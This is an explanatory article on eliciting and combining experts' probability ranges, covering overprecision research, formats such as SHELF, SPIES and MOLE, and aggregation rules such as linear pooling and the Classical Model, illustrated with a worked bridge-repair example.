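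A second decision is whether to find out more before choosing. Analysts use the expected value of perfect information, the most it would be worth paying to learn the truth in advance. Without that information, the city would decline the £300,000 extension, so advance knowledge would save it £700,000 whenever an overrun was coming. The expected saving is £105,000 if the chance of an overrun is 15%, and £154,000 if it is 22%. All the curves lead to the same decision about the ferry, but the value of further study differs by almost half between them.

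Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern with real experts in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*. They started from an existing model that compared two drugs for advanced prostate cancer, degarelix and triptorelin. Triptorelin causes an initial surge of testosterone, which can lead to spinal cord compression. The model needed the share of patients with this complication who become paraplegic, but no figure had been published. The original analysis had therefore treated every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

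Six urologists and oncologists estimated the share with two methods, in random order. The histogram method was SHELF's roulette, with 20 crosses as counters. In the hybrid method, they gave a lowest, highest and most likely value. A formula split the range on each side of the most likely value into two equal intervals, and the experts gave a probability for each of the four intervals. This differs from the MATCH tool's hybrid method. Grigore and colleagues fitted a beta curve to each answer and pooled the results, both with equal weights and with weights based on a test question whose answer was known.

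| Input to the model | Average share paraplegic | Cost per QALY | Value of perfect information, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expert input | 50% | £134,400 | £35.48 |
| Histogram, equal weights | 10% | £174,200 | £6.35 |
| Histogram, weighted | 9% | £175,500 | £4.93 |
| Hybrid, equal weights | 14% | £162,600 | £9.27 |
| Hybrid, weighted | 19% | £170,100 | £7.57 |

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life in full health. The British health service normally pays £20,000 to £30,000 for one, so degarelix was poor value in every row, whichever format and experts were used.

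The value of perfect information, calculated at £30,000 per QALY, fell by 74% to 86% once the model included expert input. Most of the fall came from having any expert input at all, whichever method was used. Grigore and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the starting assumption ruled nothing out. But with the same weighting, the hybrid method gave a value about 50% higher than the histogram method. With equal weights and 10,000 patients who stood to benefit, perfect information would be worth £92,700 by the hybrid method and £63,500 by the histogram method. An £80,000 study could therefore be worth considering under the hybrid figure, but could not pay for itself under the histogram figure.

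The fall shows how much the doctors ruled out, but not whether they were right to do so. If they were too certain, the calculation undervalued further research. The study also casts some doubt on using feedback as a check, because every expert accepted the fitted curves from both methods as accurate even though the pooled results differed. With six experts, Grigore and colleagues could not establish which method was closer to the truth.

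### What a probability question leaves out

The question about 60 weeks makes sense only if the repair has one duration and everyone agrees when it ends. Suppose the contractor plans to reopen one lane in week 50 and the rest in week 65. The answer "50 to 65" gives both dates. "What is the chance that the bridge is closed for more than 60 weeks?" has no right answer until somebody defines "closed", and readers would wrongly take a probability of 50% to mean that the contractor was unsure. SHELF's agreed definition makes the probability meaningful, but the final distribution no longer shows that the original question was vague. The council may need to know this if it has promised the public that the bridge will "reopen".

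True spread causes the same difficulty. In the marble task, someone who saw every marble and drew "2 to 5" could not have given the chance of a number above 4 without asking which row was meant. One of the seven doctors Grigore and colleagues interviewed gave up on the histogram partly because the test question covered several groups of patients, and the doctor objected to mentally merging them into a single distribution.

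A range can include this kind of spread but doesn't separate it from doubt, so it is usually better to split the question, as SHELF's extension method does. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the foundations are cracked, and that the chance of passing 60 weeks is 50% if they are and 10% if they aren't. Her overall chance is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%, the same as before. At 18%, the city would decline the £300,000 extension and expect to lose £180,000. If divers inspected the foundations first, the city could buy the extension only if they found cracks, and its expected cost would be 0.2 × £300,000 + 0.8 × £100,000 = £140,000. The inspection is therefore worth up to £40,000, which the city could not have worked out from the 18% alone.

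## Which ways of asking yield ranges of the right width?

In earlier research, 90% ranges usually contained the truth between 30% and 60% of the time, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). In newer experiments, reported in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, people estimated each quantity twice, and their 90% ranges contained the truth about 30% to 35% of the time both times. The hit rate was almost the same whether they had been told to break the question into easier parts or to consider the opposite of their first answer.

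The lognormal curve that the SHELF facilitator fitted to the engineer's quartiles gives a 90% range of 20 to 82 weeks. If her 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, 20 to 82 weeks is really a 50% range. A lognormal curve with that 50% range has a 90% range of about 7 to 230 weeks, which is too wide to be much help to a city that has to book a ferry.

### Do experts give better ranges than novices?

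McKenzie and colleagues tested whether people who know more about a subject give ranges closer to the right width. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% ranges on 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half of the questions and novice on the other. The researchers told participants to expect about four of the 40 correct answers to fall outside their ranges.

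On questions with a percentage as the answer, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth, which raises the hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On questions that asked for a quantity, such as the number of undergraduates, the experts did a little better, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this is an exception, because the true answers to the IT questions averaged over 27 billion and the students may have struggled to give wide enough ranges for numbers that large.

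An expert can be worth consulting even if her hit rate is no better than a novice's. Suppose an engineer and a layperson give ranges for how many weeks bridge repairs will take, and their hit rates are the same. If the layperson's ranges are twice as wide and he misses by twice as many weeks, the engineer's average interval score is half his (lower is better), because the score adds the width of the range to a penalty proportional to the size of the miss.

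People who rely on experts seem to expect experts' ranges to contain the truth more often than they do. McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to another 136 students and asked them to predict the results. The students predicted that experts' ranges would contain the truth about 75% of the time and novices' ranges 48%. They were roughly right about the novices and far too optimistic about the experts, though they correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges that were closer to the truth.

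The study tested how much people knew about a subject, and neither group made such estimates for a living. The IT professionals also filled in their forms unsupervised and could have looked up answers, although the instructions forbade it. But professionals judging quantities in their own fields have not done much better. McKenzie and colleagues cite work from 1992 in which specialists in advertising, petroleum and money management gave 90% and 95% ranges that contained the truth 40% to 60% of the time. They also cite a 2003 comparison of exchange-rate forecasts, in which the 90% ranges of experts and of well-informed novices contained the truth equally often, between 40% and 56% of the time. One large American manufacturer planned the capacity of a new factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales, but the range was too narrow and the factory could not meet demand.

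### How random error lowers the hit rate

Some of the shortfall would appear even if people's ranges were the right width on average. Suppose the engineer's beliefs are accurate and follow a normal curve, but she is inconsistent in turning them into numbers. Half of her 80% ranges are half as wide as they should be, and the other half are one and a half times as wide. The narrow ranges contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 95% of the time, for an average of 71%. Narrowing a range lowers its chance of containing the truth by more than widening it by the same amount raises it, because the probability is densest near the middle.

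The same errors would cut the hit rate of her 90% ranges to 79%, but the hit rate of her 50% ranges to only 48%. Random error therefore lowers hit rates most at high confidence levels, where researchers have found the most overprecision.

But random error cannot explain the whole problem. For it alone to reduce the hit rate of 90% ranges to 50%, the engineer would have to do something like alternate between ranges of zero width and ranges twice as wide as they should be. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that variation in width can produce overprecision, but that the main cause is ranges that are systematically too narrow. Some were only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

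The two causes need different remedies. Averaging the bounds from an engineer's repeated judgements, or from several engineers, partly cancels random errors but does not correct a consistent habit of giving narrow ranges.

### Asking for each end separately

Soll and Klayman also compared asking for a single 80% range with asking two separate questions, one for each bound. The single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the two-question ranges 57%, according to *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a forum post co-written by Matthew Mandelkern. Splitting the question made a large difference, but the ranges were still much too narrow. Assuming a normal curve, the single ranges were about 40% as wide as they should have been, and the two-question ranges about 62%.

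In a 2005 study by Teigen and Jørgensen, which Mandel and colleagues summarise, one group gave both bounds, a second gave only the lower bound and a third gave only the upper bound. The range formed from the second and third groups' bounds was wider than the first group's range. This supports the idea that thinking about each end alone brings different evidence to mind.

The advantage of asking separate questions does not always appear. In an experiment by Haran, 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the temperature a month ahead in several formats. Their single 90% ranges and the ranges built from two separate 95% questions both contained the truth 74% of the time. The equal rates were a coincidence, since 26 people had ranges that contained the truth in only one of the two formats. The ranges from separate questions were nearly 10 degrees Fahrenheit wider on average, but a few extremely wide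 ones may have raised the average without adding many hits. Everyone used all the formats, so an answer in one could have influenced the next.

*The case for overconfidence is overstated* offers a different explanation for the advantage of separate questions. People asked for a range tend to answer narrowly because they want to be informative. When they are asked how confident they are that a number is above some value, "95%" rules out no more values than "50%" does, so that wish no longer affects their answer. This explanation fits questions about confidence better than questions that ask for each bound separately. A lower bound of 35 weeks still rules out more values than a lower bound of 20, so an engineer who wants to be informative has a reason to raise it.

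The same post lists findings that are hard to explain if people take the stated percentage literally. In one study, people's 99% ranges were statistically indistinguishable in width from their 75% ranges. In another, people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated that about six were right. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Teigen and Jørgensen similarly found that people who had just produced 90% ranges for quantities such as the population of Spain expected them to be right far less often than 90% of the time, in one case about half the time.

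If people know that their "90% ranges" have less than a 90% chance of containing the answer, they may be misreading the request rather than overrating their knowledge. A reader of the post objected that anyone who understood the instructions and was paid for calibration would still be making a mistake by answering too narrowly. The post's author replied that most of the studies didn't pay people in a way that rewarded honest ranges, and doubted that there was a good way to do so. Rewarding people for each range that contains the answer encourages them to widen their ranges without limit. Rewarding an overall hit rate of 90% encourages them to make nine ranges in ten wide enough to be certain of containing the answer and the tenth certain to miss it. The interval score avoids both problems because it penalizes width on every question. An experimenter could pay people according to their interval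 scores and see whether the narrow ranges persist.

### Letting the expert choose the confidence

Teigen and Jørgensen found less overprecision when people assigned a confidence level to a given range than when they produced a range for a given confidence level. Hansson, Juslin and Winman, in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, attribute this difference to the small number of cases people have in mind when they answer.

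Suppose the engineer can recall five earlier repairs and treats them as representative of all repairs. If she uses the shortest and longest of the five as the ends of her range, it will cover only about two-thirds of all repairs on average. (For n cases chosen at random, the average is (n − 1)/(n + 1).) If somebody instead gives her a range and asks how likely the repair is to fall inside it, she can answer with the share of the five that do, which may be wrong on any one occasion but is right on average. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which models many kinds of judgement as the result of mental sampling, gives essentially the same explanation. It describes the ranges people produce as far too narrow and their judgements of given ranges as well calibrated.

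That second description may be too generous. Welsh and colleagues point out that in the 2004 work by Winman, Hansson and Juslin, people were still somewhat overconfident when they judged ranges given to them. They also cite a 2016 experiment by Ferretti and others, which found only a limited benefit when the same people first produced a range and then evaluated it, as experts do in the four-step method.

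When the elicitor sets the confidence level, the level chosen also affects whether the ranges are the right width. Mandel and colleagues report that Budescu and Du, in 2007, found 90% ranges too narrow, 70% ranges about right and 50% ranges too wide. The 50% ranges in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* were also too wide. People gave quartiles for questions about bingo balls and about weights, and the truth fell between the lower and upper quartiles 66% and 69% of the time.

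Neither random error nor a small mental sample should make 50% ranges too wide. The excess width makes more sense if people give much the same range whatever percentage the elicitor asks for, because a range that contains the truth about 70% of the time is too wide at 50% and too narrow at 90%. But 90% ranges usually contain the truth well under 70% of the time, so this cannot be the whole explanation either.

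The 50% result matters for SHELF because SHELF takes its probabilities from the middle of the distribution. If the engineer's 50% range of 30 to 54 weeks captured the true value as often as the ranges for bingo balls and weights did, it would do so about 67% of the time. Her 90% range of 20 to 82 weeks would then capture it about 98% of the time. Her distribution would be too wide, whereas SHELF is designed to prevent distributions that are too narrow. People guessing at bingo balls are a poor model of experts who have read a dossier, but a facilitator should not assume that every error in a quartile makes the distribution too narrow.

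### Ranges with no stated confidence

People who give a range without a probability can't be overprecise in the strict sense, because they haven't claimed a particular hit rate. Their ranges can still miss the true value most of the time. In *Self-selected interval judgments compared to point judgments*, 31 people each made 45 judgements of the weights of boxes of different sizes, choosing their own ranges. Only 290 of the 1,395 ranges (21%) contained the true weight.

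The task was hard because box size creates an illusion in which the smaller of two equally heavy boxes feels heavier. But individual hit rates ran from 0% to 76% and correlated at .82 with the average width of each person's ranges, so much of the difference in hit rate came from how wide a range each person usually gave. In the marble task, where people could see what they didn't know, the ellipses came much closer to the full set of possible values.

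### Four steps against three

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step method on professionals. Epidemiologists and public health experts, 21 in one study and 24 in another, predicted rates of infectious disease. In a third study, 34 ecologists and biologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies combined, the experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

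They call this a substantial improvement on previous studies, but the comparison is weak because those studies had different participants and questions, and hit rates vary greatly from one set of questions to another. The direct comparison with the three-step method in the second and third studies is better evidence. It favoured four steps by 0.61 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but the confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be negligible or very large. The two studies had 58 experts in total, too few for a much more precise estimate.

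Both methods ask for the bounds before the best estimate. Mandel and colleagues tested that order in three online experiments with a total of 550 people. Participants answered the four-step questions, and the experimenters varied only whether the best estimate came first or last. Every answer was a percentage. Some questions tested general knowledge, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Others had answers that could not be looked up, such as the share of survey respondents who had petted a cat in the last three days.

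Whether people gave the bounds before or after their best estimate made no significant difference to the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or how often they contained the truth. Eight of nine tests also found no significant effect on the best estimates. But in all three experiments, the best estimates were about 1.5 to 2 percentage points closer to the truth when the bounds came first, compared with an average error of about 21 points. The pooled advantage was 0.285 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.117 to 0.453). Mandel and colleagues think such a small gain doesn't justify three extra questions if the elicitor only wants a best estimate. An elicitor who needs the bounds anyway can get the gain with no extra questions by asking for them first.

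Other studies have mixed results on whether giving a best estimate first narrows the range. Mandel and colleagues note that in 1991 Block and Harper found better calibration when people wrote down a best estimate before the range. Soll and Klayman found the same hit rate whether the median came before, between or after the bounds. In an experiment by Welsh and colleagues with screens of circles, people who gave a best guess first had about the same hit rate as people who didn't. On this evidence, the order SHELF and IDEA prescribe does no harm but would not cure overprecision.

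### Could the rescaling rule explain the misses?

Mandel and colleagues rescaled every range to 80% confidence with the IDEA protocol's straight-line rule. The rescaled ranges contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time in the three experiments, 13 to 18 points short of 80%. Because the rule can make ranges too narrow, part of the shortfall might come from the rescaling rather than the participants' judgments.

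The average stated confidence was about 74%. At that level, the rule multiplies the width of a range by 80/74, or 1.08, but a normal distribution requires 1.14. A perfectly calibrated person's rescaled ranges would contain the truth about 78% of the time, so the rule accounts for about two percentage points of the shortfall.

Most of the misses must have come from ranges that were too narrow for the confidence people claimed, even though individual answers varied around the average. If everyone had stated 50%, the lowest figure the form accepted, the rule would still have given calibrated people a hit rate of 72%. For people who stated more than 80%, the rule narrowed their ranges too little, which pushes the hit rate up.

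The 50% minimum may have led some people to overstate their confidence. The participants were also less careful than a city's engineers would presumably be. The researchers kept 550 of the 1,312 people who completed the three surveys, after removing those who failed checks or gave unusable answers. In the first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of four answers were incomplete or illogical, for example with a best estimate outside the range. In the third, a reminder that the lowest value should be lower than the others helped cut this share to 11%.

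### Bins and pairwise choices

The largest gains in hit rate come from methods in which people never name the ends of a range. In SPIES, they divide 100% probability among bins, and in MOLE, they repeatedly choose which of two numbers is closer to the truth. The table compares these methods, and the two-question method, with asking for a single range in the same experiment.

| Experiment | Target | Single range | Alternative |
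|---|---|---|---|
| Soll and Klayman, bounds asked separately | 80% | 39% | 57% |
| Haran, Pittsburgh temperature, bounds asked separately | 90% | 74% | 74% |
| Haran, Pittsburgh temperature, SPIES | 90% | 74% | 88% |
| Haran, Washington temperature, SPIES | 90% | 29% | 74% |
| Haran, US presidents, SPIES | 90% | 54% | 77% |
| Welsh and colleagues, circles on a screen, MOLE | 100% | under 30% | about 85% |

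Haran's two temperature experiments are weaker evidence about calibration than the percentages suggest. Within each experiment, everyone was forecasting much the same weather, with temperatures between 67°F and 73°F in Pittsburgh and between 31°F and 40°F in Washington. Nearly everyone looks well calibrated when the day is ordinary and overprecise when it is unusually cold. That may be why single ranges did so much better in Pittsburgh (74%) than in Washington (29%). The comparison between formats is sounder because both were tested on the same weather.

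The experiment on presidents is a better test because all the participants knew that the answers lay between 1900 and 1999, so SPIES could not have helped only by showing them a plausible scale. The 334 participants estimated the years in which 16 twentieth-century presidents were first elected, using SPIES for half of the presidents and 90% ranges for the other half. The ranges from SPIES were twice as wide, averaging 36 years instead of 18, but their midpoints were no closer to the truth.

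Whether the extra width improved the ranges depends on how far the narrow ones missed. If SPIES had widened every range by 9 years on each side, the interval score's penalty for width would have risen by 18 points per question. At 90% confidence, each year of a miss adds 20 points. The 23% of SPIES ranges that still missed would have missed by 9 years less, which lowers the penalty for misses by about 0.23 × 9 × 20, or 41 points per question, before counting the ranges that became hits. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that the gain from fewer and smaller misses outweighed the loss of informativeness. The single ranges were so narrow that almost any widening would have improved them.

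SPIES also widened the ranges people later gave without it. People who had used it for the first eight presidents gave 90% ranges averaging 21 years for the rest, compared with 16 years for people who began with ranges. Haran takes this as a sign that the method changes how people think about the quantity, rather than only widening ranges by arithmetic. The later ranges were still far narrower than the SPIES ones, so practising with bins doesn't replace using them on the real question.

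The MOLE result is less impressive than it looks, because MOLE's ranges ruled out so little. Each of the 31 students whose answers Welsh and colleagues kept made ten estimates in each of four formats. In the three direct formats, the ranges averaged 72 to 84 circles wide and contained the true number less than 30% of the time, although the students rated their confidence at about 75%. MOLE's ranges averaged 264 circles wide, on a scale from 0 to 400. The screens always showed between 100 and 300 circles. The students did not know this, but someone who did could have answered "100 to 300" every time and always been right, with a narrower range than MOLE's average.

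The best guesses are the stronger argument for MOLE. For the typical student, the guesses that the program calculated correlated at .79 with the true numbers, while the guesses in the direct formats had correlations close to zero. Some of that advantage may have come from MOLE requiring people to look at each screen for longer. The circles stood in rows and columns, so a patient student could have counted them, though Welsh and colleagues saw no sign that anyone did. They ran a further experiment to separate the effect of the method from that of longer exposure.

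MOLE has also done well on questions closer to the engineer's. In *Reducing overconfidence in forecasting with repeated judgement elicitation*, people forecast values 7 and 28 days ahead, and the gap between stated confidence and hit rate was more than 25% with direct ranges and 7% with MOLE. The outcome of a bridge repair takes longer than 28 days to learn, but these forecasts were also about an uncertain future, rather than a picture in front of the person.

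### What is known about structured sessions?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that the few experiments comparing variable interval methods, such as quartiles, with fixed interval methods, such as roulette, are inconclusive. In one, four people forecast temperatures. Two gave seven quantiles each by bisection, and the other two gave probabilities for temperature ranges of fixed width around a median. With two people per method, the experiment could not separate differences between the methods from differences between the people.

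Dividing the possible values into bins does not by itself make experts reliable. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1991 study in which finance students assigned probabilities to six fixed ranges of stock price change. The graduate students were more overconfident than the undergraduates, although the two groups made very similar predictions.

None of these experiments compared a SHELF session, or the four-step questions, with a single typed range. The closest comparison of one step with several is between the three direct formats in the circles experiment. The first asked for a lowest and a highest value, the second asked for a best guess before these, and the third showed people values outside their range and let them revise it. All three did about equally badly. The third format resembles a SHELF facilitator asking the engineer to imagine hearing that the repair took 112 weeks. In the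 experiment, though, a computer showed the values and nobody had to explain why they were impossible. A facilitator asks for reasons, which may be what makes this step effective.

The nearest thing to evidence about a full protocol is a 1982 study of professional auditors that McKenzie and colleagues describe. The experimenters trained the auditors in detail, asked them for several quantiles for the balances in financial statements, discussed their answers with them and let them revise. The auditors' 98% ranges contained the truth 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% ranges were too wide. Those are by far the best hit rates that any of these professionals achieved at high confidence. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the results could be due to the training, the chance to revise, the use of several quantiles or the auditors' familiarity with account balances.

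The city could leave its question as it is and widen the engineer's ranges afterwards by a standard factor, but that factor is hard to choose. Haran's single 90% ranges contained the truth 74% of the time in one city and 29% in another, so a correction fitted to the first would have been far too small for the second. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), thinks that no mathematical fix will work consistently but that some psychological manipulations might help a lot, though he says he doesn't know this literature very well. A correction fitted to the engineer's own record on similar repairs would be safer than one based on students' ranges, but the city would need to have kept her earlier ranges and the dates those bridges reopened.

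## What happens when several experts' ranges are combined?

The city has asked three experts about the same bridge but needs a single answer to book the ferry. The engineer's quartiles are 30, 40 and 54 weeks, the inspector's are 32, 44 and 60, and the planner's are 46, 62 and 84. Combining these into one answer is called aggregation, which an analyst can do by calculation or the experts can do by discussion. The table is based on a lognormal curve fitted to each expert's quartiles.

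| Rule | From the 50% ranges | From the 90% ranges | Chance of more than 60 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the bounds | 36 to 66 | 23 to 102 | 32% |
| Average the probabilities | 34 to 66 | 22 to 107 | 32% |
| Outer envelope | 30 to 84 | 20 to 129 | none given |
| SHELF group's agreed distribution | 35 to 64 | 22 to 99 | 30% |
| Performance weights | 30 to 55 | 20 to 85 | 19% |

To average the bounds, the analyst takes the mean of each quantile across the three experts, so the combined lower quartile is (30 + 32 + 46)/3 = 36. The linear pool with equal weights instead averages the experts' probabilities for each duration. The engineer gives an 18% chance of more than 60 weeks, the inspector 25% and the planner 53%, so the average is 32%. The outer envelope runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound and has no probability attached. Performance weighting is a linear pool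 that gives more weight to experts with better records. Here the engineer gets 76% of the weight, the inspector 24% and the planner none, for reasons explained below.

The £300,000 ferry extension is worth buying if the chance of passing 60 weeks is above 30%. The city would buy it based on either average of the three answers, but not if the same answers were combined with performance weights. The SHELF group's figure is almost exactly on the threshold.

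### Why averaging the bounds gives a narrower range

Suppose one expert is sure that the repair will take 20 to 30 weeks and another is sure that it will take 60 to 70. Averaging the bounds gives 40 to 50 weeks, a range that is as narrow as either answer and that both experts consider impossible. Averaging the probabilities puts half of the total probability on each expert's range, which gives a wide distribution that reflects their disagreement.

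Variance, the square of the standard deviation, makes the difference exact. For the linear pool,

variance of the pool = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means.

Averaging quantiles leaves out the variance between the experts' means. If all the experts' curves are normal, the combined standard deviation is the average of theirs, however far apart their medians are. For other shapes, it can't be larger than that average. Suppose the three experts had normal curves with means of 40, 44 and 62 weeks, each with a standard deviation of 15. Averaging their quantiles would give a standard deviation of 15, and averaging their probabilities would give √(225 + 92), or about 17.8. Both combinations have a mean of 48.7 weeks. The management-science paper *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two averages always have the same mean and that the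 quantile average always has the lower variance.

If the experts are overprecise, the extra width that comes from their disagreement makes up for some of the uncertainty they left out. If each expert's range is already about the right width for what she knows, the extra width can make the pool too wide. *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, by Yu, Taylor and Meng, describes this fault.

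For professional experts, pooling seems to give more accurate results than averaging quantiles. Cooke (2023), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, applied three rules to 49 studies in which experts had also answered questions with known answers. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the accuracy of the averaged quantiles in 28 studies, the equally weighted pool in 2, and the performance-weighted pool in 3.

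### Do combined ranges contain the truth more often?

Averaging experts' lower bounds and upper bounds produces a range whose width is the average of theirs. Averaging can therefore raise the hit rate (how often ranges contain the true value) only by moving the range closer to the truth, which happens when some experts guess too high and others too low.

Researchers have tested ways of combining ranges on answers from earlier experiments, sorting people into random groups of different sizes. One set of answers came from 33 traders at a German bank and 62 finance students, who gave 90% ranges for 20 quantities. Their individual ranges contained the truth 33% of the time on general knowledge and 22% on economics and finance. Averaging the bounds, or taking the median of each bound, raised these rates slowly and never brought them near 90%, even in groups of 64. A few extreme answers also distorted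 the averages, and trimming the highest and lowest bounds first gave better results. The outer envelope's hit rate approached 100%, but its ranges were too wide to be informative.

One compromise rule takes the lower quartile of the group's lower bounds and the upper quartile of its upper bounds. This ignores the most extreme answers but still gives a wider range than averaging does. In Soll and Klayman's data, where 25 students had given 80% ranges, the rule's ranges contained the truth 81.5% of the time in groups of eight, while averaged ranges never did so more than 65% of the time. But in Budescu and Du's data, business students' 90% ranges for stock prices contained the truth 82% of the time before they were combined. The compromise rule's ranges were too wide there for groups of four or more, and taking the median of each bound worked best.

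An analyst therefore has to know how overprecise the experts are before she can choose a combination rule that corrects for this, and she can only guess if the panel has no track record.

### Counting how many ranges cover each value

All of the rules above except the envelope need a stated confidence for their result to be interpretable as a probability. The Interval Agreement Approach (IAA), which Christian Wagner and colleagues published in 2015, works on ranges without a stated confidence. For each value on the scale, it plots the share of experts whose range includes that value.

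For the bridge, the three experts' ranges are 30 to 54, 32 to 60 and 46 to 84 weeks. One range covers 30 to 32 weeks, two cover 32 to 46, all three cover 46 to 54, two cover 54 to 60, and only the planner's covers 60 to 84. The curve rises in steps to a plateau between 46 and 54 weeks and then falls. Its height shows agreement between ranges and should not be read as probability, because the linear pool puts only 13% of its probability on those weeks.

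An analyst who wants one number from the curve can take the middle of the plateau, 50 weeks, or the centroid, which is the point where the shape under the curve would balance. Ellerby and Wagner (2022), in *Does Permitting Uncertain Estimates Help or Hinder the Wisdom of Crowds?*, show that the centroid is a weighted average of the midpoints of the ranges:

centroid = Σ midpoint × (1 + width) / Σ (1 + width).

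The engineer's range has a midpoint of 42 weeks and a width of 24, the inspector's 46 and 28, and the planner's 65 and 38. The centroid is about 53 weeks, compared with 51 for the plain average of the midpoints, because the planner's wider range gets 42% of the weight and the engineer's narrower one 27%. Ellerby and Wagner point out that giving the most weight to the least certain expert is the reverse of what most people would expect from a sensible weighting.

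### Sweets in a jar and penguins in photographs

Narrow ranges deserve extra weight only if they are more accurate. Ellerby and Wagner tested this with 80 people on the University of Nottingham's campuses, who looked at a jar of sweets and judged its weight and the number of purple, yellow, green and orange sweets in it. Half marked a single point on a line for each question, and the other half drew an ellipse covering the range in which they thought the right answer lay.

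To compare the ellipses with the single points, Ellerby and Wagner reduced each ellipse to its midpoint. On a common scale of 0 to 120, the average individual error was 22.8 for the midpoints and 23.5 for the points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study had an 81% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference but only a 21% chance for a small one.

| How the group's answers were combined | Average error of the group estimate |
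|---|---|
| Mean of the single points | 18.4 |
| Median of the single points | 19.3 |
| Mean of the ellipses' midpoints | 15.5 |
| Centroid of the agreement curve | 16.0 |
| Peak of the agreement curve | 22.1 |

The group using ellipses did slightly better on most rules, but these are averages over only five questions from two different sets of people. Most of the remaining error was shared, and no averaging method removes an error that nearly everyone makes. The jar held 106 yellow sweets, and both groups' average estimates were about 42 too low. The peak of the curve did worst, probably because it discards the few high answers that would have raised the estimate.

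The width of an ellipse had no detectable relation to its error, so giving more weight to people with narrower answers would not have improved the group's estimate. Ellerby and Wagner suggest this was because people had little to gain from trying hard, since a random draw decided who won the jar, and because nobody could be well justified in being sure when many of the sweets were hidden.

A second study changed both conditions. At an online workshop, 22 people estimated the number of penguins in four photographs. The penguins could be counted, and there were 51, 212, 23 and 51. A prize of 100 Australian dollars went to the person whose ranges contained the right number most often, with ties going to the narrowest ranges. This time wider ranges had significantly larger errors. The link was strongest for small estimates and disappeared at about 150 penguins in the fitted model.

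The study, which Ellerby and Wagner present as a pilot, doesn't show whether the prize or the countable pictures made the difference. The prize also gave contestants a reason to draw very wide ranges, because narrowness only broke ties. For the city, the two studies suggest that an engineer's narrow range deserves extra weight only when she could have found out the answer and had a reason to try.

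### Probability or possibility?

Kenyeres, Abonyi and Kummer (*Probabilistic or possibilistic expert knowledge modeling?*, 2025) studied the same problem with ten experts, who gave ranges for nine properties of a manual waste-sorting system, such as the purity of its output. They compared two methods of turning a range into a curve. The probabilistic method spreads a total probability of 1 evenly over the range, so narrower ranges give higher curves. The possibilistic method gives every value inside the range a possibility of 1, however wide the range is, and may let the edges slope.

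Suppose three experts give the ranges 1 to 3, 1 to 4 and 3.5 to 4.5. Two of the ranges include 2 and only one includes 4.25, so the average of the possibility curves is higher at 2 (two thirds against one third). The average of the probability curves is higher at 4.25 (0.33 against 0.28), because the only range that includes 4.25 is narrow and so has a high probability density. If the possibility curves have vertical edges, their average is the same as the agreement curve.

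Kenyeres and colleagues then measured how far the mean of each combined curve was from the right answer. The probabilistic method did better on quantities where the narrower ranges were more accurate, and the possibilistic method did better where the wider ranges were. Much of this result follows from how the means are calculated. The mean of the averaged probability curve is the plain average of the midpoints, while the mean of the averaged possibility curve, like the centroid, gives more weight to wide ranges, which helps when those ranges are more accurate.

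In practice, it is hard to know in advance which case applies. Kenyeres and colleagues suggest that an analyst might judge this from the make-up of the group, for instance whether it includes confident beginners. They cite an earlier comparison over many data sets that found no significant difference between the two approaches on average.

### How the Classical Model scores experts

The Classical Model uses the experts' records to combine their ranges. Alongside the real questions, each expert gives her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a set of calibration questions, also called seed questions, from her own field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) analyses 49 studies in which experts answered between 7 and 21 of these questions, most often ten.

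The three quantiles divide the scale into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true values should fall below her 5% quantile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between her median and her 95% quantile, and 5% above her 95% quantile. Suppose the city finds ten old repairs whose durations the three experts don't know, and counts how many of the true durations fall in each expert's bins.

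| Expert | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Inspector | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 24% |
| Planner | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0 |

The analyst compares the observed shares s with the expected shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) by calculating

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

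where N is the number of questions. For the inspector this is 3.56. Statistical accuracy is the probability that an expert whose quantiles were right would get a figure at least that large by bad luck. The analyst reads it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, and for 3.56 it is 0.31. The planner's 90% ranges missed six times out of ten, where one miss was expected, and the probability that an accurate expert would do so badly is about 0.002.

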